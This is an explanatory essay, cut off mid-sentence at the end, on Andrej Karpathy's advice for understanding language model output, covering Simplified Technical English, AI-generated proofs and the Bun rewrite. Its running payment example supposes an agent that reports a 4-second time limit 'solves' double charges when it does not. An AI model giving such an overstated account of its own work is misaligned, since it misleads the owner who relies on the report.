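# Andrej Karpathy's advice on understanding language model output

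## What Karpathy wrote and where it came from

On 2 October 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and teacher, posted advice on X about how to understand what language models produce. A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in words, code or other formats. A prompt is a person's request to the model. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Output is whatever the model produces, such as an answer, a report, a program, a proof or a table of data.

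Karpathy began by predicting that people will spend more and more of their time trying to understand language model output. He then named four forms in which to ask for an explanation, using the words "But even better" to rank each one above the last.

Karpathy put plainer text at the bottom. He suggested asking for an explanation in ASD-STE100, the standard for Simplified Technical English, which the European aerospace industry developed in the 1980s for aircraft maintenance manuals. According to *AI大神Karpathy最新洞察*, a Chinese retelling by the WeChat account 恶人笔记 from about a day later, he found that models know the standard well and write clean, readable text when they follow it. Anyone who finds the result too strict can ask the model to go only 80% of the way. Diagrams and images come next, because people often find a picture easier to take in than a paragraph. Karpathy put web pages above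 them. When the reader asks for HTML, the code behind web pages, the model returns a styled page that can include animation and some interaction.

His favourite was the custom explainer video, and he gave a sample prompt for making one on a chosen subject. The video was to be in the style of 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's animated mathematics channel, with narration through the API of ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices.

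The post ends with two claims. The first is that as models do more of the legwork, people's work moves up to oversight (checking, directing and approving what a model does) and understanding. Karpathy also argued that intelligence and code have become so plentiful that it now makes sense to have a model build large, custom, throwaway pieces of software that nobody would once have thought worth the trouble. An explainer video, for example, used to need an audience big enough to justify weeks of work, but if a model does the work, the video can be worth making for one viewer. Mistakes in such a video are less likely to be caught, though, because its only viewer asked for it because he did not understand the subject, whereas a published video has thousands of viewers, some of whom report the mistakes they spot.

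Within hours, the post and three related ones had drawn about 479,000 views. The financial news site Wallstreetcn carried the Chinese retelling, and by November the developer Dodaios had published *ste80-humanizer*, a tool that gives agents instructions for rewriting text 80% of the way to the standard and credits the method to Karpathy. Others had the idea before him. In August 2026, the blogger Kuber Mehta's *Humanising LLM Outputs is Dumb* (2026) described standing instructions to answer only in ASD-STE100 as something he had been seeing a lot lately, and freshbrewed.science's *A 1980s Airline Repair guide may be a cure for AI Slop* (2026) covered the same habit that month. Karpathy brought the tip to a much larger audience and ranked it alongside three other forms.

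Karpathy supported the advice with his own experience. He reported no tests of readers, no timings and no comparison of one form with another. 恶人笔记 nevertheless presented the tips as techniques that Karpathy had personally verified, which greatly changes the meaning. His liking for diagrams is evidence only about what suits him. Experiments would be needed to find out whether other people understand more from a diagram than from the paragraph it replaces, and whether they notice when the diagram is wrong.

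### Karpathy's career and his employer

Still, Karpathy's experience is unusually relevant. According to his website, he was a founding member of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then director of AI at Tesla, where he led the computer vision team for the Autopilot driving system. During his doctorate at Stanford, he designed and led the university's first course on deep learning, the method behind today's language models. The course enrolled 150 students in 2015 and grew into one of the largest classes there. He has since posted lectures on language models on YouTube. He also coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by telling a model what one wants and paying little attention to the code.

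Since May 2026 Karpathy has worked for Anthropic, which sells the language model Claude. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, he announced the move on 19 May and joined the team responsible for pre-training, the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge. His task was to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. He said he remained "deeply passionate about education" and would return to it in time.

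Karpathy's commercial interest deserves some weight because his advice tells people to use models more. Someone who follows it asks for a second product to explain the model's first answer, and the richer forms take more computing to make. A web page, for example, needs many more tokens than a short written answer. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models write in and companies commonly bill by. However, the four tips work with any capable model, and the sample prompt for a video sends the reader to ElevenLabs, a different company. Parts of the idea are also older than his job. His interest doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who have nothing to sell.

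### Earlier versions of the idea

Karpathy had been working towards the October list for about a year. *Quote by Andrej Karpathy*, a November 2025 blog entry by Everton Colombo, preserves a post in which Karpathy described his habit of reading everything with a language model, including blogs, articles and book chapters. He read each text himself on a first, "manual" pass, had the model explain and summarise it on the second, and asked the model questions on the third. He wrote that he usually came away with a better understanding than if he had simply moved on.

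That comparison is weak. Three passes over a chapter should beat one, with or without a model, and Karpathy did not compare his method with three ordinary readings. The order of the passes is more interesting. He read the original first, so he could compare the model's explanation with what he had read. The October list has no such step. It starts with output that may be too long or too technical to read unaided, so the reader may read the explanation before the output itself, or instead of it.

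In the same post, Karpathy suggested that writers might increasingly write for a language model instead of for another person, because once the model "gets it", it can fit the idea to each reader. Eleven months later, he applied this idea of an explanation for an audience of one to web pages and videos. A month after the post, in a long essay called *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he looked ahead to models that answer with a generated visual interface instead of the text they return now. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted the essay on 19 December.

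Karpathy made the argument most fully in a post on 11 May 2026, eight days before he announced his move to Anthropic. The archive htmlcapsule preserves the text as *On HTML as the current best default for LLM output* but gives no date. The date comes from the identification number in the post's address, which encodes the time of posting. Karpathy was responding to someone else's article. The newsletter aiquill, in *is markdown dead long live html*, reported that he had reposted a piece in favour of HTML, and the software developer Allen Pike (2026), in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out*, credits that case to Thariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic. So Karpathy's preference for web pages predates his job there by only a week or so, and it came from his future employer's staff.

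In the May post, Karpathy suggested ending a query with "structure your response as HTML" and opening the resulting file in a browser. Slideshows had also worked for him. More generally, he wrote that people prefer to speak to an AI system and to get pictures, animation or video back. His reason was that around a third of the brain deals with vision, which makes vision "the 10-lane superhighway of information into brain".

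This is a weak argument for pictures over text, because reading is visual too. Measuring how much a person understands after a minute with each would help the claim, but the share of the brain that handles vision doesn't measure that. Pike, who builds voice-driven software, accepts Karpathy's conclusion but gives a more practical reason for it, which is delay. He writes that in a spoken conversation, a lag of more than about 200 milliseconds makes interruptions awkward and annoying, and the speakers go back to stiffly taking turns. They will wait about a full second for something to appear on a screen. A system that listens to speech and answers with visuals therefore has more time to work out a good answer than one that has to talk back. However, this reason concerns the comfort of the exchange, and a prompt and pleasant display can still leave a reader confused.

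Karpathy also described how he expected the format of answers to develop. The first stage was raw text, which he called hard to read. The second was Markdown, a simple way to add headings, bold type and tables to text, which he considered the default at the time. The third was HTML, which he called an "early but forming new good default". After some unnamed steps, the last stage was interactive videos and simulations that a neural network generates directly through diffusion, the method image generators use. He wrote that the technology for this last stage did not exist yet.

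Karpathy acknowledged a difficulty with it. When ordinary code draws a chart, it computes the exact height of each bar from the data, and anyone can read the calculation. A diffusion network produces an image that looks right, but there may be no calculation behind the bar. For Karpathy, how to combine the two kinds of output was one of many open questions. The input side was also unfinished. He wanted to be able to point at things on the screen, as he would with a person sitting next to him.

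Unlike this sequence, the October list leaves out Markdown and gives diagrams a place of their own. It also adds Simplified Technical English at the bottom, the only one of these steps that changes the words themselves rather than how they are displayed. The video at the top is no longer a guess about future technology. A model can write code for Manim, the open-source animation program that Sanderson began for his channel, and a second service can read the script aloud, so the video can still have the exactness of code. But a video in the style of 3Blue1Brown isn't interactive, as the best form Karpathy could imagine in May was. By ranking it above the web page, where a reader can move a slider and see what changes, he put watching above trying things out, and he gave no reason for the change.

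Karpathy had also made versions of his two closing claims before. Philipp Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises a 2026 talk in which Karpathy said the skills left to humans are taste, specification and oversight, with people keeping the design in their heads while agents build. He insisted that professionals remain as responsible for the software as before. The point about throwaway software goes back at least to June, when Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy's reaction to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He wrote that working software now "comes out on a tap" and that he felt his own demand for it growing. He cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. He listed explainers, visualizers and "bespoke single-use apps" among the things one could now simply ask for.

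In *HackerTube*, published four weeks after the October post, Karpathy (2026) gave an example from his own weekend. Tired of YouTube's recommendations, he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to build a replacement from videos recommended on the technology forum Hacker News. The model went through the forum's comments, kept about 40,000 that recommended a video, and built a site with 6,454 videos on 150 topics. This took around two hours. Karpathy explained that he no longer reads or writes code and only talks to Claude. He said the only manual work was creating an access key, starting a rented server and buying the domain name.

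This is very strong support for the claim about cheap software, but it fits less well with the claim that people's work is moving up to oversight and understanding. Karpathy left it to the model to "secure, harden and optimize" a public website, and his list of manual tasks doesn't include reviewing the result. That is probably fine for a hobby site full of video links, but it would be a poor approach for a site that handles other people's money.

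### The payment example

To compare the four forms, suppose an online shop takes 10,000 payments a day. For each payment, the shop's program sends a request to a payment server, which charges the customer's card and replies. If no reply arrives within 2 seconds, the program treats the request as lost and resends it once.

In this shop the request has never been lost. The server is charging the card and its answer is merely slow, so the repeat charges the customer a second time. Of all answers, 3% take longer than 2 seconds and 1% take longer than 4. The number of double charges is the number of payments multiplied by the share of answers that miss the time limit:

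10,000 × 0.03 = 300 double charges a day.

The shop has two obvious fixes. It can make its program wait longer. With a limit of 4 seconds, only the slowest 1% of answers trigger a repeat, which leaves 100 double charges a day (10,000 × 0.01). Or the program can attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each payment and use the same label when it sends that payment again. The server records each label and rejects any request whose label is already recorded. If the limit stays at 2 seconds, the program still sends 300 repeats a day, but none of them charges a customer's card.

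| Set-up | Repeats sent per day | Double charges per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second limit, no label | 300 | 300 |
| 4-second limit, no label | 100 | 100 |
| 2-second limit, unique label | 300 | 0 |

A longer limit makes repeats rarer, but a limit of a few seconds can't rule them out because some answer may always take longer. A label makes repeats harmless however slow the answers are.

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to investigate, and the agent writes in its report, "A 4-second limit solves the problem." This is false, because 3,000 payments would still go through twice over a 30-day month. It is easy to believe, though, since the longer limit does remove two thirds of the double charges and complaints would drop at once. The sentence is also short, active and clear, so the owner will understand it even if the rest of the report is hard to follow.

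## Whether work is moving from producing to understanding

Karpathy expects people to spend more and more of their time trying to understand what models produce. Whether he is right depends on why they want to understand it, because a machine can do that work for them more easily for some purposes than for others.

A person may want to understand an output to check it, to decide what to do about it or to learn from it. In the payment example, the shop's owner checks the agent's report by working out whether a 4-second limit ends the double charges (it doesn't). To decide what to do, the owner also has to know that a unique label would stop all of them, how much work each fix involves and what a double charge costs the shop in refunds and lost customers. Learning is useful for longer than checking or deciding, because an owner who understands that a slow answer looks just like a lost request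 may recognise the same fault next year in the program that orders stock.

A person can do one of these without the others. The owner, for example, could decide well by hiring a good engineer and still learn nothing. *Distilling the Draught from the Downpour* (Zinner, 2026) draws a similar distinction from the writer's side. Some readers want to find a particular number, some want to compare two options, and others want to see how parts fit together. Zinner argues that a format that works for one of these purposes won't necessarily work for the others.

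### AI-generated mathematics

The most striking cases in the autumn of 2026 came from mathematics. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, and their method finds it without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the network's size. According to their account, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked these ideas carefully, then simplified and clarified the argument.

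This is almost exactly the division of labour that Karpathy describes. The paper doesn't report hours, so nobody can tell whether understanding this proof took its authors longer than understanding one of their own would have. They also did some producing, since their simplified treatment is a new text for other people to read.

The result is valuable mostly for what people can learn from it. The best earlier method without random choices was slower only by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any network a computer could ever store, so the new algorithm will hardly speed up any real program. Specialists now know that this last small factor can be removed, but they will only get an idea of how to remove it if somebody understands the proof.

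The model's own write-up may not help much with understanding. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper proving it so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". When she wanted to know what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, she asked Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. Four days before the release, Karpathy had forecast that people would use models in this way to read models' output.

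On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He published no paper. The proof was about 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called this figure a joke and that the real one was about 60,000, still far more than anyone will read.

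Volunteers first tried to shrink the code. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, and the rest provides tools for that argument, including whole mathematical theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Automatically deleting unused code could remove at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines, a cut of more than 99.5%. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while the rewrite takes an hour or two on an ordinary machine.

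Sernau's group also released a second edition for human readers, with documentation and a navigation guide. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition. The longer edition is better for following the argument, so the reduction from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 is a poor measure of how much easier the proof has become to understand.

Explaining the proof in ordinary mathematical language is a separate job, and models are speeding that up too. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, released a 164-page guide one day after the announcement and a 265-page version the next day, both written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. Two days is too short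 to judge how long the full explanation will take, but even this partial guide could not have been written so quickly without models.

Production took effort in this case too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's reporting that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. People also still choose many of the questions. Scientific American describes two papers, submitted on the same day, that both credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas behind proofs of the same result. A researcher from each team had heard the question posed at the same institute earlier that month.

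### The Bun port

In one software project, the human did much less reading. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many common memory errors before a program runs. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that a small team would need a year for the job. With about 50 automated workflows of Claude agents, it took 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

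The change added more than a million lines. Reading one line a second without stopping, a person would need over eleven and a half days, longer than the whole project took. Sumner did not try to read them all. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, read over the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the workflows and read their outputs for problems. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the process rather than the code. Early on, for example, agents working in the same folder ran commands that disturbed one another's unfinished work, so he had those commands banned from the workflow.

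Other copies of Claude did the line-by-line reading. At least two reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code handed a connection to a software library to be closed a moment later, but released the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the memory after it was released, then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing model caught the fault. After review, the code went through Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks of how the program should behave.

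According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI*, the agents finished the translation in about two days, and fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors took about another 12 hours. Most of the elapsed time therefore went on preparing the work, repairing it and getting the tests to pass. The work seems to have moved from producing to checking, though models did most of the checking too. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices. The new version seems to work well in practice, as he quotes Sumner's report that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on it since June and "barely anyone noticed".

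This job was unusually easy to hand over because the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and the tests worked on both. Sumner also had Claude closely copy the structure of the old code, partly so that his team could use their understanding of the old program to maintain the new one. A company that asks agents for a completely new program of the same size has no such understanding to start from.

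### Measuring time and learning

Testing a forecast about how people spend their time requires data on hours, but these cases mostly report lines of code and days. A good test would follow the same workers before and after they adopt AI and record how long they spend writing, reading and asking for explanations. The time code waits for review would be weaker evidence. If it rises after a company adopts AI, reviewers may be reading more code, or they may be reading the same amount while more arrives. The wait could also fall because reviewers approve code without reading it, in which case they would understand less of it.

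Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured how people used their time and what they understood afterwards. They recruited 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the others worked without one. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

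According to Anthropic's own account of the trial, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, though the account calls it "17% lower". A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The biggest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain a fault in code. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

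They saved so little time partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes, about 30% of the time allowed, writing as many as 15 requests to the assistant. Their work did shift away from writing code, but much of it became writing prompts, which Karpathy's forecast leaves out.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

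| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
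| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The top row gives some support to Karpathy's advice. Those participants had the model produce the code and then used it to understand that code. They got the best scores and took about four and a half minutes longer than the people who handed over everything. But there were only two of them. Participants also chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. A trial that told a random half of the AI users to ask for explanations would be much better evidence.

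Anthropic sells a coding assistant, and this result is unlikely to help sell it, so commercial bias is less of a worry than usual. The age of the assistant in the trial is a bigger problem. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and answered questions in a sidebar. Current agents can complete whole tasks alone, so participants today would have less reason to look at the code at all. The quiz came straight after the task, so it covers only what people remembered for a few minutes.

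*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce any limit on AI, so two users can submit equally good work while one is learning and the other is letting a model do the practice. Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with those contests admitting people who use AI to add to their practice and keeping out those who use it to replace practice. The study is observational, so it can't rule out other differences between the two groups, but it shows why good output is poor evidence that its author understands it.

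### Outsourcing thinking but not understanding

Karpathy gave his main argument for the forecast in a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia. Dubach quotes him as saying, "You can outsource your thinking, but you can’t outsource your understanding." Karpathy reasoned that he is still part of the system. Agents can do the work, but he has to know what they are trying to build, why it is worth building and how to direct them. That information still has to get into his brain, and he felt he was becoming the bottleneck.

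The slogan is trivially true of learning, since nobody can learn Trio for someone else. It is much less convincing as a claim about what people need to understand, because they rely on other people's understanding all the time. The shop's owner, for example, takes card payments without knowing how the encryption works. Whether a person has to understand something depends on what they must do with it and whether they can trust someone else to do it for them.

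Nearly all of Karpathy's reasons concern making decisions. People can know what to build and why it is worth building without reading the code, and he seems to have stopped doing much of that reading himself. In the same interview, he said that he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected the model and that he trusted it more and more. His argument therefore supports a narrower forecast than the one he made in October. It gives people a reason to spend time on goals, options and consequences, but little reason to spend it on the rest of the output.

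Others report the same bottleneck. The AI researcher Elie Bakouch replied to Karpathy's post that understanding is what limits his own automated research. Zinner writes that the more he uses AI on something, the more time he has to spend making sense of the output. These accounts are useful descriptions of how the work feels to people who do a lot of it, but neither man gives figures. People who find understanding easy, or have stopped bothering with it, also have less reason to write about it.

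### Letting machines do the checking

The best case against the forecast is that machines can check other machines' work. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. The code also has to compile, prove the theorem people had in mind, and not exploit a fault in the kernel. That last risk is real. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, short enough for a screenshot, that Lean marked as correct because of a bug its developers have since fixed.

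The Riemann proof passed all these checks within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the volunteers behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, describes the process. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate programs compared the theorem the code proves with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false one. Experts had to understand the statement, but nobody had to understand the argument, so someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true doesn't need to read the proof.

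After a computer has checked a proof, a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true still has most of the work to do. Proof checkers don't show which ideas matter or where else they might apply, and they would also accept a correct proof of a pointless theorem. Lack of understanding causes practical problems too. Anthropic says its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about 13 million lines long and mostly written by machine, is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Other people would normally build on such work through a shared library like Mathlib.

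A readable paper beside the code may not solve this. Torres summarises an argument by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may be no evidence that the written proof is correct. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the paper. Someone who studies the paper because the Lean code passed its check is therefore studying an argument that no computer has checked.

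Most work has no equivalent of Lean and relies on tests, which only cover the situations somebody thought of. Suppose the shop's agent tests its 4-second limit with an answer that takes 3 seconds. The program waits, charges the customer once and passes. It would fail a test with a 5-second answer, but whoever writes that test has to realise that answers can be slower than any limit the shop picks. A million tests protected Bun because its engineers had spent years finding out what could go wrong.

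Models can also look for mistakes that no one has written a test for, sometimes very quickly. On 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. Someone who understands the proof still has to judge whether a reported gap is real and whether the author can repair it. Using different models also matters. Sumner's reviewers couldn't see the reasoning of the model that wrote the code, which should make them less likely to accept its mistakes, but they were copies of that model and may have missed the same ones.

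### When people stop reading

The forecast could also fail simply because people don't bother to understand the output. Karpathy predicted what people will do, and someone who accepts an output unread spends no time understanding it, however much they would gain from trying. In the learning trial, four people handed the whole task to the assistant even though the researchers had told everyone to expect a quiz, and people at work usually don't face one. Experiments on overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, also suggest that readers may not examine the explanations they are given.

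Not reading the code is reasonable for a hobby website, but some mistakes stay hidden until they do damage. In MenuGen, Karpathy's app that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes, the agent that built it matched each customer's Google login to their payment account by email address, when it should have given every customer a permanent identification number. This worked until someone logged in with one address and paid with another, and nothing in the app's behaviour would have warned him before then. In the trial, the people who relied most on the assistant did worst on a quiz that gave heavy weight to finding faults like this.

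## Asking for text in Simplified Technical English

Some people stop reading what models write because it is hard work. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for the reasons in the grammar. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, and counted features that earlier experiments had linked to difficult reading. Models stack nouns, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator", and turn nouns into verbs, as in "calendar it". They pair words that people rarely combine. They also use verbs that normally need a person or an animal as the subject, as when an asymmetry "bites" or a function "swallows" an error.

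All nine leading models used rare word pairs, and described objects as biting or swallowing, more often than human writers did. The human texts were only a rough match because the researchers compared the chats with film subtitles. They therefore also used a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly kept the content but replaced the wording with more common phrases. This made most of the difficult features rarer, so the models could have expressed much the same content more simply.

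Clark and colleagues suspect that training causes the problem, because it rewards models for correct answers in mathematics and code, limits the space for their working, and doesn't require anyone to understand that working. To test this, they trained a model under a penalty for length. It learned to leave out optional words, even in constructions that had not appeared in that training. They counted features and did not test readers, so nobody knows how much harder this style is to understand. New models aren't always worse. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons.

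Simplified Technical English (STE) has rules against several of these habits, although aircraft manufacturers wrote them decades before anyone had a language model.

### A standard for aircraft manuals

The standard belongs to ASD, the trade association of Europe's aerospace, security and defence companies. ASD's *Frequently Asked Questions* traces it back to the 1970s, when manufacturers all wrote their maintenance manuals in English, but their English varied. Boeing and Lockheed used American English, and Hawker Siddeley used British English. English was a foreign language for the writers at Fokker and Aeritalia, and for many of the mechanics who read the manuals. About 80% of the airlines that wanted a simpler English came from non-English-speaking countries, and many European airlines had to translate parts of the manuals for their staff.

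In 1979 the Association of European Airlines asked the manufacturers to look into a shared controlled language. AECMA, the association that became ASD, decided in 1981 to design its own. In 1983 it formed a working group that included American manufacturers, and in 1986 it released the first version. The main specification for airline manuals began requiring it that same year.

The current version, Issue 9, came out on 15 January 2025. It has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, each normally with one meaning. The dictionary also lists about 1,200 words that writers must not use, with suggested alternatives.

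*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2014) defines a controlled language as one deliberately built from a single natural language by restricting its words, grammar or meanings. Speakers of that natural language must still understand most of it intuitively. The shop's owner could therefore read an STE report without knowing that STE exists. Writing STE is much harder, and ASD recommends that writers have advanced English, good technical knowledge of the subject and a thorough grasp of the rules.

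### The main rules

The dictionary causes most of the surprises. "Follow" means only "come after", so TechScribe's *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English* advises writers to replace "Follow the safety instructions" with "Obey the safety instructions". "Fall" means to move down under gravity, so writers can't use it for prices. "Oil" is a noun, so writers can use it in "the oil is dirty" but not in "oil the valve". Where English has several words for the same action, the dictionary usually keeps one, so writers use "start" instead of "begin", "commence" or "initiate".

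Some results sound odd. The standard allows "check" only as a noun, so writers have to use "do a check". *Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation*, a paper from the 1990s, mentions that an early version prohibited "Test the power supply" and required "Do a test on the power supply".

An instruction may have at most 20 words and a descriptive sentence at most 25. These limits are in paperclipai's *Simplified English*, a skill (a file of instructions that an agent loads) that also limits each sentence to one instruction. Writers phrase instructions as commands, such as "Install the component." They may use the passive only in descriptions, and only when they don't know who or what did the action. A condition the reader needs to know goes at the start of the sentence.

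The rules also exclude the present perfect ("we have received") and most words ending in "-ing". "Changing limits can cause errors", for example, could mean that errors come from limits that change or from the act of changing them. Noun groups can have at most three words.

Companies may add technical nouns and verbs from their own field, because nobody could describe an aircraft with a vocabulary of 900 words. This exception also allows jargon. "Attach an idempotency key to each request" follows the rules about length, voice and commands, but an owner who doesn't know what an idempotency key is will learn nothing from it. Anyone who asks a model for STE should also ask it to explain the technical terms.

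### Rewriting the agent's report

Suppose the agent's whole report on the double charges, including its false last sentence, reads like this:

> Customers are charged twice because payment requests time out before slow server responses arrive. The system then resends requests that the server has already processed. Raising the timeout to 4 seconds solves the problem. The longer timeout worked in a test with a simulated 3-second response, and it should be monitored for a week.

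The main rules change it as follows.

| Rule | Agent's wording | STE wording |
|---|---|---|
| At most three words in a noun group | payment request timeout threshold | time limit |
| One name for one thing | timeout threshold, threshold, limit | time limit |
| No nouns as verbs | Root-caused the double billing | We found the cause of the double charges |
| Approved meanings only | responses land | the server gave its answer |
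| No present perfect | the server has already processed | the server charged the card |
| No "-ing" verbs | triggering a resend | the program sends the request again |
| Active voice | Raising the threshold was verified | We increased the time limit to 4 seconds and did a test |
| Instructions as commands | should be followed by a week of monitoring | For one week, do a check for double charges each day |
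| Condition first | bites before slow server responses land | If an answer is late, the program sends the request again |

After these changes, the report reads:

> We found the cause of the double charges. The program has a time limit of 2 seconds for each answer from the payment server. If an answer is late, the program sends the request again. But the server charged the card after the first request. Thus, the customer pays two times.
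>
> We increased the time limit to 4 seconds and did a test. In this test, the server gave its answer after 3 seconds. The program did not send the request again.
>
> 1. Set the time limit to 4 seconds.
> 2. For one week, do a check for double charges each day.
>
> A time limit of 4 seconds stops the double charges.

The shop would have to list "charge" among its technical verbs, and someone would have to check that the dictionary allows the remaining words. Even so, the text is much easier to follow. The longest sentence has shrunk from 30 words to 16. The report has doubled in length, from 55 words to 110, because the first version packed several steps into one sentence and the owner had to separate them.

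The new version also gives the current limit of 2 seconds, which the old one left out. The agent that investigated the fault has this figure. A different model that sees only the original paragraph would have to omit the figure or guess it, so it is better to request the plainer version from the agent that did the work.

The last sentence is still false, since 100 customers a day would still pay twice. Using one name for one thing helped a little, because "the problem" became "the double charges" and the owner can now see exactly what the agent is claiming. But the rules only cover wording, so a sentence can follow all of them and still be false.

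### Going 80% of the way

Karpathy didn't define what going 80% of the way to STE means. A sensible interpretation is to keep the rules that prevent misunderstandings and relax the ones that mainly make text stiff. Simply obeying 42 of the 53 rules makes less sense, because the result would depend on which 42 were chosen.

Kuhn rates controlled languages on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. Ordinary English gets the top mark for expressiveness and naturalness and the bottom mark for precision and simplicity. Propositional logic, a formal language for combining true and false statements, gets the opposite marks. Relaxing STE moves a text towards ordinary English, so each relaxed rule should make the text more natural or let it express something useful.

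Several rules are worth keeping. Using one name for each thing matters a great deal in a report where "timeout", "threshold" and "limit" might be three settings or one. It is just as important to make clear who or what does each action, put conditions first, give one instruction at a time and break up long noun groups. The ban on turning nouns into verbs removes one of the patterns that Clark and colleagues found in models' writing.

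The dictionary is the best part of the standard to relax. An owner who reads English well gains little from "do a check" instead of "check", and ordinary verbs can vary without confusing anyone. TechScribe quotes a similar distinction from Barry Rosenberg, who wrote a textbook on technical writing. He insists that a "widget" on page 10 must not become a "gadget" on page 11, but finds some variety helpful in general verbs such as "shows".

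The present perfect should be allowed again too. "We have increased the limit" suggests that the new limit is in force, while "We increased the limit" could still be true if someone has since changed it back. In the rewritten report, the owner can't tell which limit the live program uses until they reach the instruction to set it to 4 seconds. Words ending in "-ing" are mostly harmless when the sentence has only one possible meaning. The length limits work well enough as targets.

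A prompt for the 80% version might be:

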